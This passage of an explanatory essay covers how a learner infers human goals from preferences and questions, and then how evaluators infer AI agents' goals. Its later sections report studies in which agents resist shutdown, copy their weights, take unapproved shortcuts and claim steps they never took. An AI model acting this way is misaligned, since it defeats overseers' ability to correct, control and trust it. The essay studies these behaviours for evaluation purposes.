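Adding a comparison in which both options end the same way solves this. If a delivery fills the hallway just as much while she rests, she prefers resting to collecting by a margin of 1. The learner can now work out that collecting itself has 1 less reward than resting, and that the fuller hallway is worth 4 more than the emptier one.

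If the assistant only watched Ana, it might never see such a delivery, but a designer can put that evening in a clip. Marklund and Van Roy suggest that separating goals from beliefs may require weaker assumptions with clips than with IRL, because a clip shows outcomes as well as actions, and people can judge whether those outcomes meet their goals.

### Two axioms and a theorem

Marklund and Van Roy prove that their approach can work in principle if the person satisfies two axioms. The axiom of reward representation requires that some reward function capture how the person ranks endless futures, including gambles between them. The person prefers the future with the higher average reward per step or, if the averages are equal, the one with more reward along the way.

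The alignment axiom connects preferences between clips to preferences between these endless futures. It requires the person to have a single belief, which may be wrong, about how events continue after any clip. The person then prefers clip A to clip B exactly when they would prefer A followed by the endless continuation they expect after it to B followed by the one they expect after B.

The alignment theorem has two parts. First, bootstrapped returns computed from at least one pair of reward and value functions explain all the person's preferences between clips. Second, in any such pair, the reward function ranks endless futures exactly as the person does. The learner therefore doesn't need to know what the person believes, so Ana's mistake about which containers her removal firm accepts would not distort the learned rewards.

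The axioms require a person to expect the same long-run share of time in each state wherever a clip ends, which excludes people who expect a clip to have permanent effects. In the proof, the reward that explains the choices is the true reward minus the average reward the person expects. Subtracting the same number everywhere leaves the ranking of futures unchanged, but the number isn't the same everywhere if the average depends on how the clip ended. A chess player meets the condition if every game leads to another, but not if a single game ends in permanent victory or defeat. Ana wouldn't meet it if she expected to live forever in whichever home she occupied at the end of a clip.

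They also exclude wishes that depend on something the model doesn't record. If Ana minds carrying the fifth box of the evening but not the first, the model has to include a count of the boxes carried. They also exclude people whose beliefs change while watching, as Ana's might if a box split open in a clip, though Marklund and Van Roy propose an extension for this case.

The alignment axiom can rule out even someone who ignores the future and judges clips by partial return. This exclusion is harmless because adding an imaginary state with no reward, which the person can suppose everything leads to, makes the theorem apply.

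The delivery-game experiments did not rule out that people judge clips by regret, which would create a more serious problem. If people do this and their beliefs are also wrong, a learner that fits reward and value separately still puts the mistake into the reward. Ana's assistant would then conclude that she prefers boxes to bags for their own sake.

### Two simulated people on a grid

Marklund and Van Roy tested the method on a 5-by-5 grid with two simulated people. Both want a robot to go to the top right corner, which has a reward of 1, and stay there. Every other square has a reward of 0. One person knows the robot can't pass through the outer walls. The other believes it can leave on one side and reappear on the opposite side, so this person puts a high value on the other corners, which seem close to the goal.

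Each simulated person compared pairs of random clips of length 3, with the usual logistic noise in their choices. To make the task harder, the researchers removed pairs that ended in the same square. The learner recovered the same reward function from both people despite their different beliefs. With the learned rewards rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the root mean squared error fell to 0.1 after about 15,000 comparisons.

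That is a lot of comparisons for 25 squares. The delivery-game study used 1,812 human choices in its main analysis. An error of 0.1 may also be too large. In the three-state trap, where rewards ran from −1 to 100, overstating the instrumental state's reward by 2, or about 0.02 on the rescaled range, was enough to keep the program there. Marklund and colleagues warn that perfect separation may be too difficult.

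Learning was faster when both clips ended in the same square. With a shared ending, the learner has only the rewards to estimate. The benefit was especially large when the researchers multiplied the person's values by up to 8, which slowed learning considerably when the clips ended in different squares.

Large differences in value also make choices too predictable to be informative. Suppose one clip contains 1 more unit of reward than another. If both end in the same state, people choose the clip with more reward 73 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if the rewards were equal, and this difference is easy to detect. If that clip also ends in a state worth 4 more, the extra reward raises the figure only from 98.2 to 99.3 per cent.

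### Asking what the boxes are for

The assistant can also ask Ana a question whose answer would distinguish between the explanations. "Do you want more boxes this week?" would not help, because she will say yes whichever explanation is true.

Ghose and colleagues measure usefulness with entropy, a number that is zero when one goal is certain and highest when all goals are equally likely:

H = −Σ p(goal) × log p(goal)

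The value of a question is how much its answer is expected to reduce the entropy H. Suppose the assistant finds three explanations equally likely: Ana is moving, she is building the castle, or she likes boxes. H is then log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. If Ana answers clearly and truthfully, the questions compare as follows.

| Question | Answers | Expected reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Do you want more boxes this week? | Yes in all three cases | 0 bits |
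| Would you want boxes if you had no use for them? | Yes only if she likes boxes | 0.92 bits |
| What are the boxes for? | Different in each case | 1.58 bits |

Asking a person why she wants something is the most informative, but asking whether she would still want it if it led to nothing else is enough to tell a means from an end.

The cooking robot asks a question only when its uncertainty about the recipe, measured as entropy, is high enough to justify an interruption. The penalty for interrupting is highest just after a question and falls with time. In the simulations, the robot asked about two questions per session, and the right recipe then ranked first 75 to 79 per cent of the time. Its last wrong guess came 6 or 7 per cent of the way through a session, instead of 60 per cent. The simulated cooks never made a mistake or changed their minds, so real kitchens would probably be harder.

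Language models might not ask questions unless told to. Sikes and Sreedharan (2026), in *Do You Even Know What I Want?*, gave four mid-sized open models planning puzzles in which a person had stated only some of their goals. The models also saw the plan the person expected and had to name all the goals, but none of them asked a question.

The researchers then prompted three of the models to generate questions. Most of the questions concerned the plan, including steps that the stated goals didn't require. In a puzzle about planetary rovers, one question was whether the person wanted an image of a certain target, since the plan included calibrating for it. Ana's assistant could similarly ask about the tape, because someone who merely likes boxes has little reason to seal them.

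Asking had mixed results. With one wording of the task, it raised the share of block-stacking puzzles that Gemma got completely right from 11 to 47 per cent, but Qwen's share on the rover puzzles fell from 43 to 32 per cent. After asking, both models were also more likely to add goals that the person didn't have, the same mistake the assistant made with the boxes. Another language model played the person and sometimes gave misleading answers, so the experiment is weak evidence about conversations with real people.

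Real people's statements can mislead too. Sikes and Sreedharan describe someone who asks a bank's chatbot to pay the rent, expecting it to schedule a credit card payment for the end of the month. The chatbot instead pays immediately from the person's current account, which triggers overdraft fees. The person did want to pay the rent, but didn't mention the timing or payment method they took for granted.

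Ana's explanation could also be wrong in other ways. She might say the boxes are for the move because that sounds more sensible than liking them. Or she might be right about the move but wrong about needing boxes, since the firm also accepts bags. The assistant should therefore treat her answer as limited evidence. If someone who is moving would give this reason with probability 0.9, and an embarrassed box lover with probability 0.1, her answer multiplies the odds in favor of the move by 9. The van booking, which she had to pay for, multiplied them by 100.

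### Acting before the answer is clear

The assistant can help Ana tonight without knowing why she wants boxes, because she would want one more box whether she is moving or just likes boxes. But a standing order for a box every week is right only if she likes them.

Suppose that 50 of those deliveries would arrive after the move. Each is worth 3 to her if she likes boxes and costs her 1 if she doesn't, because she has to recycle it. If p is the probability that she likes boxes, the expected total is:

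50 × [3p − (1 − p)] = 200p − 50

The order is worth placing only if p is above 0.25. At odds of 50 to 1 in favour of the move, p is about 0.02 and the expected total is −46.

A more cautious choice can be better even when the standing order looks worthwhile. If p is 0.5, the order has an expected value of 50. The assistant could instead send one box after the move and continue only if Ana is pleased with it. If her reaction is clear, this is worth 150 half the time and −1 the other half, or 74.5 on average. Asking her first would be worth 75, minus the inconvenience of interrupting her.

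At odds of 50 to 1, a reliable answer would be worth only about 3, so the assistant might reasonably order nothing for the new home without asking her. The entropy rule doesn't account for these stakes, so it treats a small doubt the same way whether the decision is about one box or a year of deliveries.

The cooking robot scores each action by how well it serves every plausible goal and adds up the scores, which favours actions that suit many dishes. In one of three trials with real people, though, a participant asked for "something quick" and began to make a smoothie, and the robot started blending when it should have been fetching more ingredients. Blending cannot be undone, so this mistake is more serious than fetching an extra banana, which does little harm.

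The assistant could place a recurring order of boxes for Ana that ends on moving day unless she renews it. If she is moving, the boxes stop coming when she no longer needs them, and if she likes boxes, she only has to renew the order.

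## Reading the goals of AI agents from short observation

Developers and outside evaluators who give an AI agent a short test before people rely on it are in much the same position as Ana's assistant. Suppose an agent spends an hour on a simulated company network and copies its own files to a second server. The log would show the same command under any of four explanations. The agent may have made a backup because the job called for one, or prepared for a shutdown that would leave the job unfinished. It may keep copies of itself for their own sake, or it may have repeated a pattern from its training data, in which many scripts begin with a backup.

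An evaluator can restart an agent from the same point, change one detail and watch again, which the assistant could not do with Ana's week. But the assistant could start from how common house moves are, while nobody has comparable figures for why AI agents copy files. Assumptions borrowed from human behaviour may not hold for them.

### A key with and without a door

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran this kind of comparison on GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI language model. The model saw a text map of a small maze and chose one step at a time until it reached a goal square. In one version, it had to fetch a key to open a locked door that blocked the way. In 100 runs it took the key every time, opened the door and reached the goal.

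In a second version, the researchers removed the door and left the key. The agent still reached the goal in 98.9 per cent of runs, but it took the key in only 17 per cent. An evaluator who saw only the first version would have had 100 runs consistent with the agent wanting keys for their own sake. The second version shows that the agent had mostly taken the key as a means to reach the goal.

The useless key still influenced the agent somewhat. When the agent made a move that was not on a shortest path to the goal, it moved towards the key 75 per cent of the time. Such moves made up only about 3 per cent of the total, and some would have gone towards the key by chance, because roughly half of all possible moves in an open grid bring the agent closer to any given square.

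A third version, with two equally short paths to the goal and a useless key on one of them, gives clearer evidence. An agent with no preference would take the key about half the time, but this agent took it in 67.3 per cent of runs. It reached the goal in 71.4 per cent of runs, compared with 75.5 per cent in the same maze without a key, but a gap of four runs in 100 could easily be chance.

If the agent has a goal of collecting keys, it is a weak one. If we treat each run as a single softmax choice, the agent's log odds of taking the key are about −1.6 when the key may require a detour and 0.7 when it lies on one of two equal paths. An agent that got a small reward from keys, too small to justify the detour, would behave this way.

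Arghal and colleagues suggest a learned association instead. Keys usually lead to progress in games, the model has presumably learned this from its training text, and the task in the prompt doesn't always override it. The key may also be a distraction because it stands out on a plain map. The three mazes can't distinguish these explanations, but further versions could. If the cause is an association with games, a spoon in place of the key should have little effect on the agent. If any unusual object distracts the agent, the spoon should attract it too. If the agent values keys for their own sake, it should accept a longer detour as long as the key is worth it, even when told in the prompt that keys are useless. The association seems the most likely explanation for a model trained on so much human text, though nobody has tested it in these mazes.

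### What the activations added

Arghal and colleagues also examined the model's activations, the numbers its layers compute as it runs. They trained small classifiers, called probes, to predict from these numbers what was on each square of the map. The better type of probe got about 70 per cent of squares right. It located the agent and the goal only roughly, but its estimates were off by less than two squares on average, even on the largest maps (15 squares by 15).

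On average, 58 per cent of the agent's moves that were wrong on the real map would have been right on the decoded one. In those cases, the agent may have been heading for the goal with an imprecise idea of where it was. The share of wrong moves this explains is probably lower, since an inaccurate map will also make some wrong moves look right by chance.

Another set of probes predicted the agent's upcoming moves. After the model had reasoned about the maze, the best probe identified the next move 66 per cent of the time, against 25 per cent for guessing. Before the reasoning, its accuracy was only 42 per cent, but it predicted longer sequences better than it did afterwards. It got all of the first five moves right in 7.3 per cent of cases, against 0.1 per cent for guessing. The model seems to represent a rough plan before it reasons and mainly the next step afterwards.

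None of this shows why the key attracted the agent. The researchers used the probes on ordinary mazes with a single goal, and the probes could label a square as agent, goal, wall or open space, but not as a key. A model can also hold information that it does not use, as the experiments on rhyming couplets showed. Arghal and colleagues replaced activations to shift the apparent position of the agent or the goal, but this changed the model's choices only when they did it in every layer at once.

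### Agents that learned to collect keys

An evaluator can mistake an agent's means for its end, but an agent can also come to treat a means as an end during its own training. Langosco, Koch and colleagues give the classic example in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021). They trained a program in mazes containing keys and chests, and rewarded it only for opening chests. Each chest used up one key. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth having.

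The researchers then tested the program in mazes with twice as many keys as chests. It usually made detours to collect every key before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless and the delay reduced its discounted reward. Occasionally it got stuck trying to reach the pictures of keys in the corner of the screen, which only showed the keys it had already collected.

An evaluator would have much better grounds for concluding that this program pursues keys for their own sake than Ana's assistant had for its conclusion. Langosco and colleagues suggest that the program learned more easily from keys because it came across them more often than it got a reward. They use the term goal misgeneralization for the general problem, in which an agent remains competent in a new situation but pursues the wrong goal. They also accept that some other objective might explain what they saw.

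In another of their experiments, the agent did not clearly have a single objective. It learned to reach a coin that was always next to the wall at the right-hand end of a level. One part of the agent chose the moves, while another estimated the value of each situation. When the researchers made the wall passable, the agent walked through it and kept going right in all 114 runs in which it reached the wall, even though its value estimates were highest just before the wall. The two parts had learned different substitutes for the coin, so an evaluator who inferred the goal from the value estimates would have mispredicted the moves.

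Short training episodes can cause the same problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) describes agents that gather apples and can pick up shields against monsters. A monster is destroyed when it runs into a shielded agent, so late in a long episode there may be none left. An agent trained on 25-step episodes kept collecting shields in longer ones, and gathered fewer apples than an agent trained on 200-step episodes. An agent trained on 100-step episodes had experienced periods without monsters, and it behaved almost exactly like the one trained on 200. The first agent's training episodes had always ended before such a period, much as the assistant's record ended before moving day.

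More varied training is the obvious remedy, and in the coin game, placing the coin at random in just 2 per cent of the training levels helped a great deal. But Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, prove that a few such levels don't guarantee that an agent learns the right goal. Suppose scores run from 0 to 1, and the wrong goal leads to bad behaviour in only 1 per cent of levels. An agent that pursues the wrong goal then loses at most 0.01 on average, so training that stops within 0.01 of the best possible score may produce that agent. A preference learner faced the same difficulty with the 99-day worker.

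Abdel Sadek and colleagues' alternative is to train on whichever levels give the agent the most regret. If a mouse has learned to run to the corner where the cheese usually is, its regret is highest in mazes with the cheese somewhere else, so it trains on more of those. They prove that an agent which comes within 0.01 of the ideal under this method also comes within 0.01 of the best average score on any mix of levels. In grid worlds, existing versions of the method prevented agents from learning the wrong goal better than standard training did, though not always. The method requires a reward that is correct even in the rare levels. If the agent is given a learned reward for keys, the method would train it more thoroughly to collect them.

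### When the shortcut is no use

*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, May 2026) is a benchmark that applies the same logic beyond mazes, to tasks more like the work companies now give AI agents. It has seven jobs on a simulated computer system, each with an official procedure and a shortcut, such as using another team's budget without approval. Each job has eight versions, most of which differ from another version in a single respect. Ten models attempted each version three times, for 1,680 runs in all, and the researchers used fixed rules to check what the agent had done to the system.

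The agents took the shortcut in 86 runs, or 5.1 per cent. How often they did so depended on the version. Each version had 210 runs, so the published differences correspond to these counts:

| Change | Shortcuts before | Shortcuts after | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| The official procedure can't finish the job | 4 | 37 | +15.7 |
| The rules permit the shortcut | 4 | 17 | +6.2 |
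| The rules are vague about the shortcut | 4 | 14 | +4.8 |
| The prompt says success is critical | 4 | 4 | 0.0 |
| A permitted shortcut no longer helps with the job | 17 | 1 | −7.6 |

The last row is the closest equivalent to removing the door. The rules permitted the shortcut in both versions, so an agent that liked taking it for its own sake would have had no reason to stop when it became useless. The agents almost entirely stopped taking it, which suggests that they had used it to finish the job. The first row also supports this interpretation, although Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues warn that the size of that effect depends on how they built the blocked versions.

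The agents' records mostly fit this explanation too. The researchers reviewed all 86 cases and found that the shortcut served the task in 83. In 74 of those, the agent had tried the official procedure first.

But there were only 86 cases. Two Gemini models accounted for 57 of them, and three of the seven jobs accounted for 73. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never took a shortcut, so we can't learn from the benchmark what would motivate them to take one. Newer models have since replaced several of those tested.

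Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues are cautious about inferring motives. Their label for a shortcut describes the type of action, not its cause, and they treat the models' written reasoning as fallible evidence. Only 11 runs contained a clear remark about being in a test, but a model might recognise a test without mentioning it. They also found no direct evidence of coherent planning against users' interests. Even if an agent takes a shortcut to finish a job, the benchmark can't show whether finishing jobs is its final goal or a means to another goal.

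### Which goal, and in whose world?

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, doubt that tests like these can identify a goal at all. In their example, a mouse in a maze might want this piece of cheese or any piece, and it might want to eat it now or save it for later. It might only want to stop being hungry. All of these goals produce the same run through the maze. A further test could rule out some of them, but more detailed descriptions would always remain. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that a measure of goal-directedness shows how well a model fits a system, not what the system objectively wants.

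They also doubt that a network's goal can be read from its internals. They trained up to 1,000 simple networks, each on one of two tasks, then trained a classifier to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifier did no better than chance. They argue that networks can implement the same goal in so many ways that it leaves no recognisable pattern. This is a good reason not to expect a probe built for one model to work on another. But the classifier was given only raw weights, whereas Arghal and colleagues recorded activations while the model was solving a particular maze, and recovered the rough position of the goal.

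The point about levels of detail seems right, but it weakens comparisons between possible goals less than it weakens claims about an agent's one true goal. Removing the door distinguishes "take the key to get out" from "take the key for its own sake", however finely one describes either. As with Ana's reasons for moving, an evaluator can stop adding detail once the remaining descriptions all call for the same precautions. Rajcic and Søgaard do not object to using such measures as practical tools, provided that researchers state their assumptions.

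A second objection applies even if the evaluator knows the agent's goal exactly. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, describe a medical AI that chooses between two treatments to give patients the best chance of a good outcome. It has learned precisely how patients do on each treatment. The evaluator must now predict which treatment it will choose for patients who also take a drug that fixes their blood pressure at a certain level.

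Bellot and colleagues construct two models of the world that agree on everything the AI and its evaluator have observed. In both, treatment A has worked for 40 per cent of patients and treatment B for 60 per cent. They differ in how hidden traits of the patients, such as attitudes to health, combine with blood pressure to produce the outcome. For patients on the new drug, they give opposite advice:

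| | Treatment A works for | Treatment B works for |
|---|---|---|
| First world model | 20% | 80% |
| Second world model | 80% | 40% |

The evaluator can't tell which model the AI has learned, and so can't predict its choice. Prediction is even harder if the evaluator is also unsure of the goal. Bellot and colleagues show that past behaviour gives no information about what an agent will do in a new setting if its real goal could be entirely unrelated to the one the evaluator measures. The agent that avoids a useless key might not have noticed that the door was gone, or might expect a door further on.

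Their results also show that observing an agent in several environments narrows the range of actions it might take in a new one, as does assuming that its real goal is closely related to the measured one. *General agents contain world models* (2025) proves that one can extract a model of the environment from the policy of an agent that achieves goals requiring many steps. The extracted model is more accurate if the agent can achieve longer goals, and the proof gives no useful guarantee for an agent that only pursues the next step. It is encouraging that one can in principle recover the expectations of agents with long plans, because their means are the easiest to mistake for ends. But the method needs the agent's policy across many goals, which is much more than an hour's log provides.

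A related worry is that an evaluator may mistake incompetence for indifference. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, deal with this by comparing an agent's result with the best it could have achieved given its abilities:

goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (best result within its abilities − random result)

In one of their tasks, a model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, using slightly unreliable measurements. The researchers first test separately how well it can estimate the height of one block. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that random towers average 15 centimetres, a model with this skill could average 17, and the tested model averages 16.5. It scores 0.75 because it achieved 1.5 of the possible 2 centimetres of improvement. Most of the models they tested in early 2025 scored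 below 1, often because they took too few measurements. The score helps an evaluator decide whether an agent is really trying to do its task, but it can't show whether the agent has goals other than the one the evaluator supplied.

### Do AI agents try to stay switched on?

These difficulties all arise in the dispute over self-preservation. Almost any goal gives an agent some reason to keep running until the goal is achieved, but an agent could also, in theory, value its own continuation as an end. *Detecting Intrinsic and Instrumental Self-Preservation in Autonomous Agents* (2026) notes that the two can produce very similar behaviour. It proposes distinguishing them with a statistical measure of how tightly the parts of the agent's internal state are linked, on the hypothesis that the measure is higher when continuation is an end. As with any probe for goals, researchers would first have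 to validate the measure on agents whose goals they already know.

A third possibility is that the agent has no stable goal of either kind and is responding to how the test is written. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, October 2026) reviewed 19 studies of dangerous properties in AI systems, two of them on self-preservation, and found that the evidence can't yet rule this out.

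The first study put 16 models into crises in which they faced replacement or a conflict over their goals. Many took harmful action, but the scenarios left no other way for a model to protect its goal, so it may just have been solving the problem it was given. Some models justified their actions by citing the company's interests rather than their own. In the second study, a model behaved differently when it had information suggesting that training would change its values, and it sometimes tried to copy its weights elsewhere. It did much less of this when the researchers removed the explicit information about the threat.

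Uuk and colleagues conclude that role-playing and instruction-following remain possible explanations. They rate the evidence for self-preservation "weakly plausible", which in their scheme describes the quality of the evidence, not the probability that the property exists. Their caution is justified, but the effect of removing information about the threat is weaker evidence than it may seem. An agent that protects itself as a means to another goal would also stop if it didn't know about the threat, just as Ana wouldn't collect boxes if she didn't know she was moving.

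The review covers studies found up to August 2025, and later tests have tried to separate the explanations. *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) asks a model whether an upgrade should go ahead, once in the role of the system facing replacement and once in the role of the replacement. Some models recommended against the upgrade in the first role and for it in the second, most often when it offered an improvement of less than 2 per cent. The role must be responsible, since the facts are the same both times, but a model that was merely acting its assigned part would also reverse its advice.

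*SurvAIval*, a benchmark by Zhang, Li and colleagues (November 2026), put 15 models through 142 conversations in which a simulated person handed the agent a decision about itself, such as whether to accept a shutdown or give up access to a system. The agents acted to prevent, delay or reverse the outcome in 26.4 per cent of runs, ranging from 4 per cent for Gemini 4 Argon to 64 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro. In 43 per cent of the runs where agents acted this way, the agent appeared to comply in the conversation, and only the log showed that it had not taken the step it promised or claimed to have taken.

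The researchers also changed one pressure at a time. When agents faced restrictions instead of deletion, the share of runs in which they blocked the outcome fell from 24 to 12 per cent. Only this change reduced the cases in which agents cited their own fate, while four others reduced the cases in which they cited the task.

Zhang and colleagues make no claim about intent, so their results don't establish that the first group preserves itself for its own sake and the second for the sake of the job. They treat an agent's stated reason separately from its behaviour because the two can differ. The comparison between deletion and restriction doesn't isolate a terminal goal either. A restricted agent can still do some of its work, so it loses less than a deleted one whether it values its existence or only its work.

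A better test would keep the threat of deletion but show the agent that its work was complete, or that its replacement would do every remaining task equally well. An agent that had resisted only to get the work done should then allow the shutdown, while one that valued its own continuation should still resist. An agent might also resist because it was playing the role of a threatened machine, so the evaluator would have to repeat the test in an ordinary maintenance job, with wording that didn't suggest that role.
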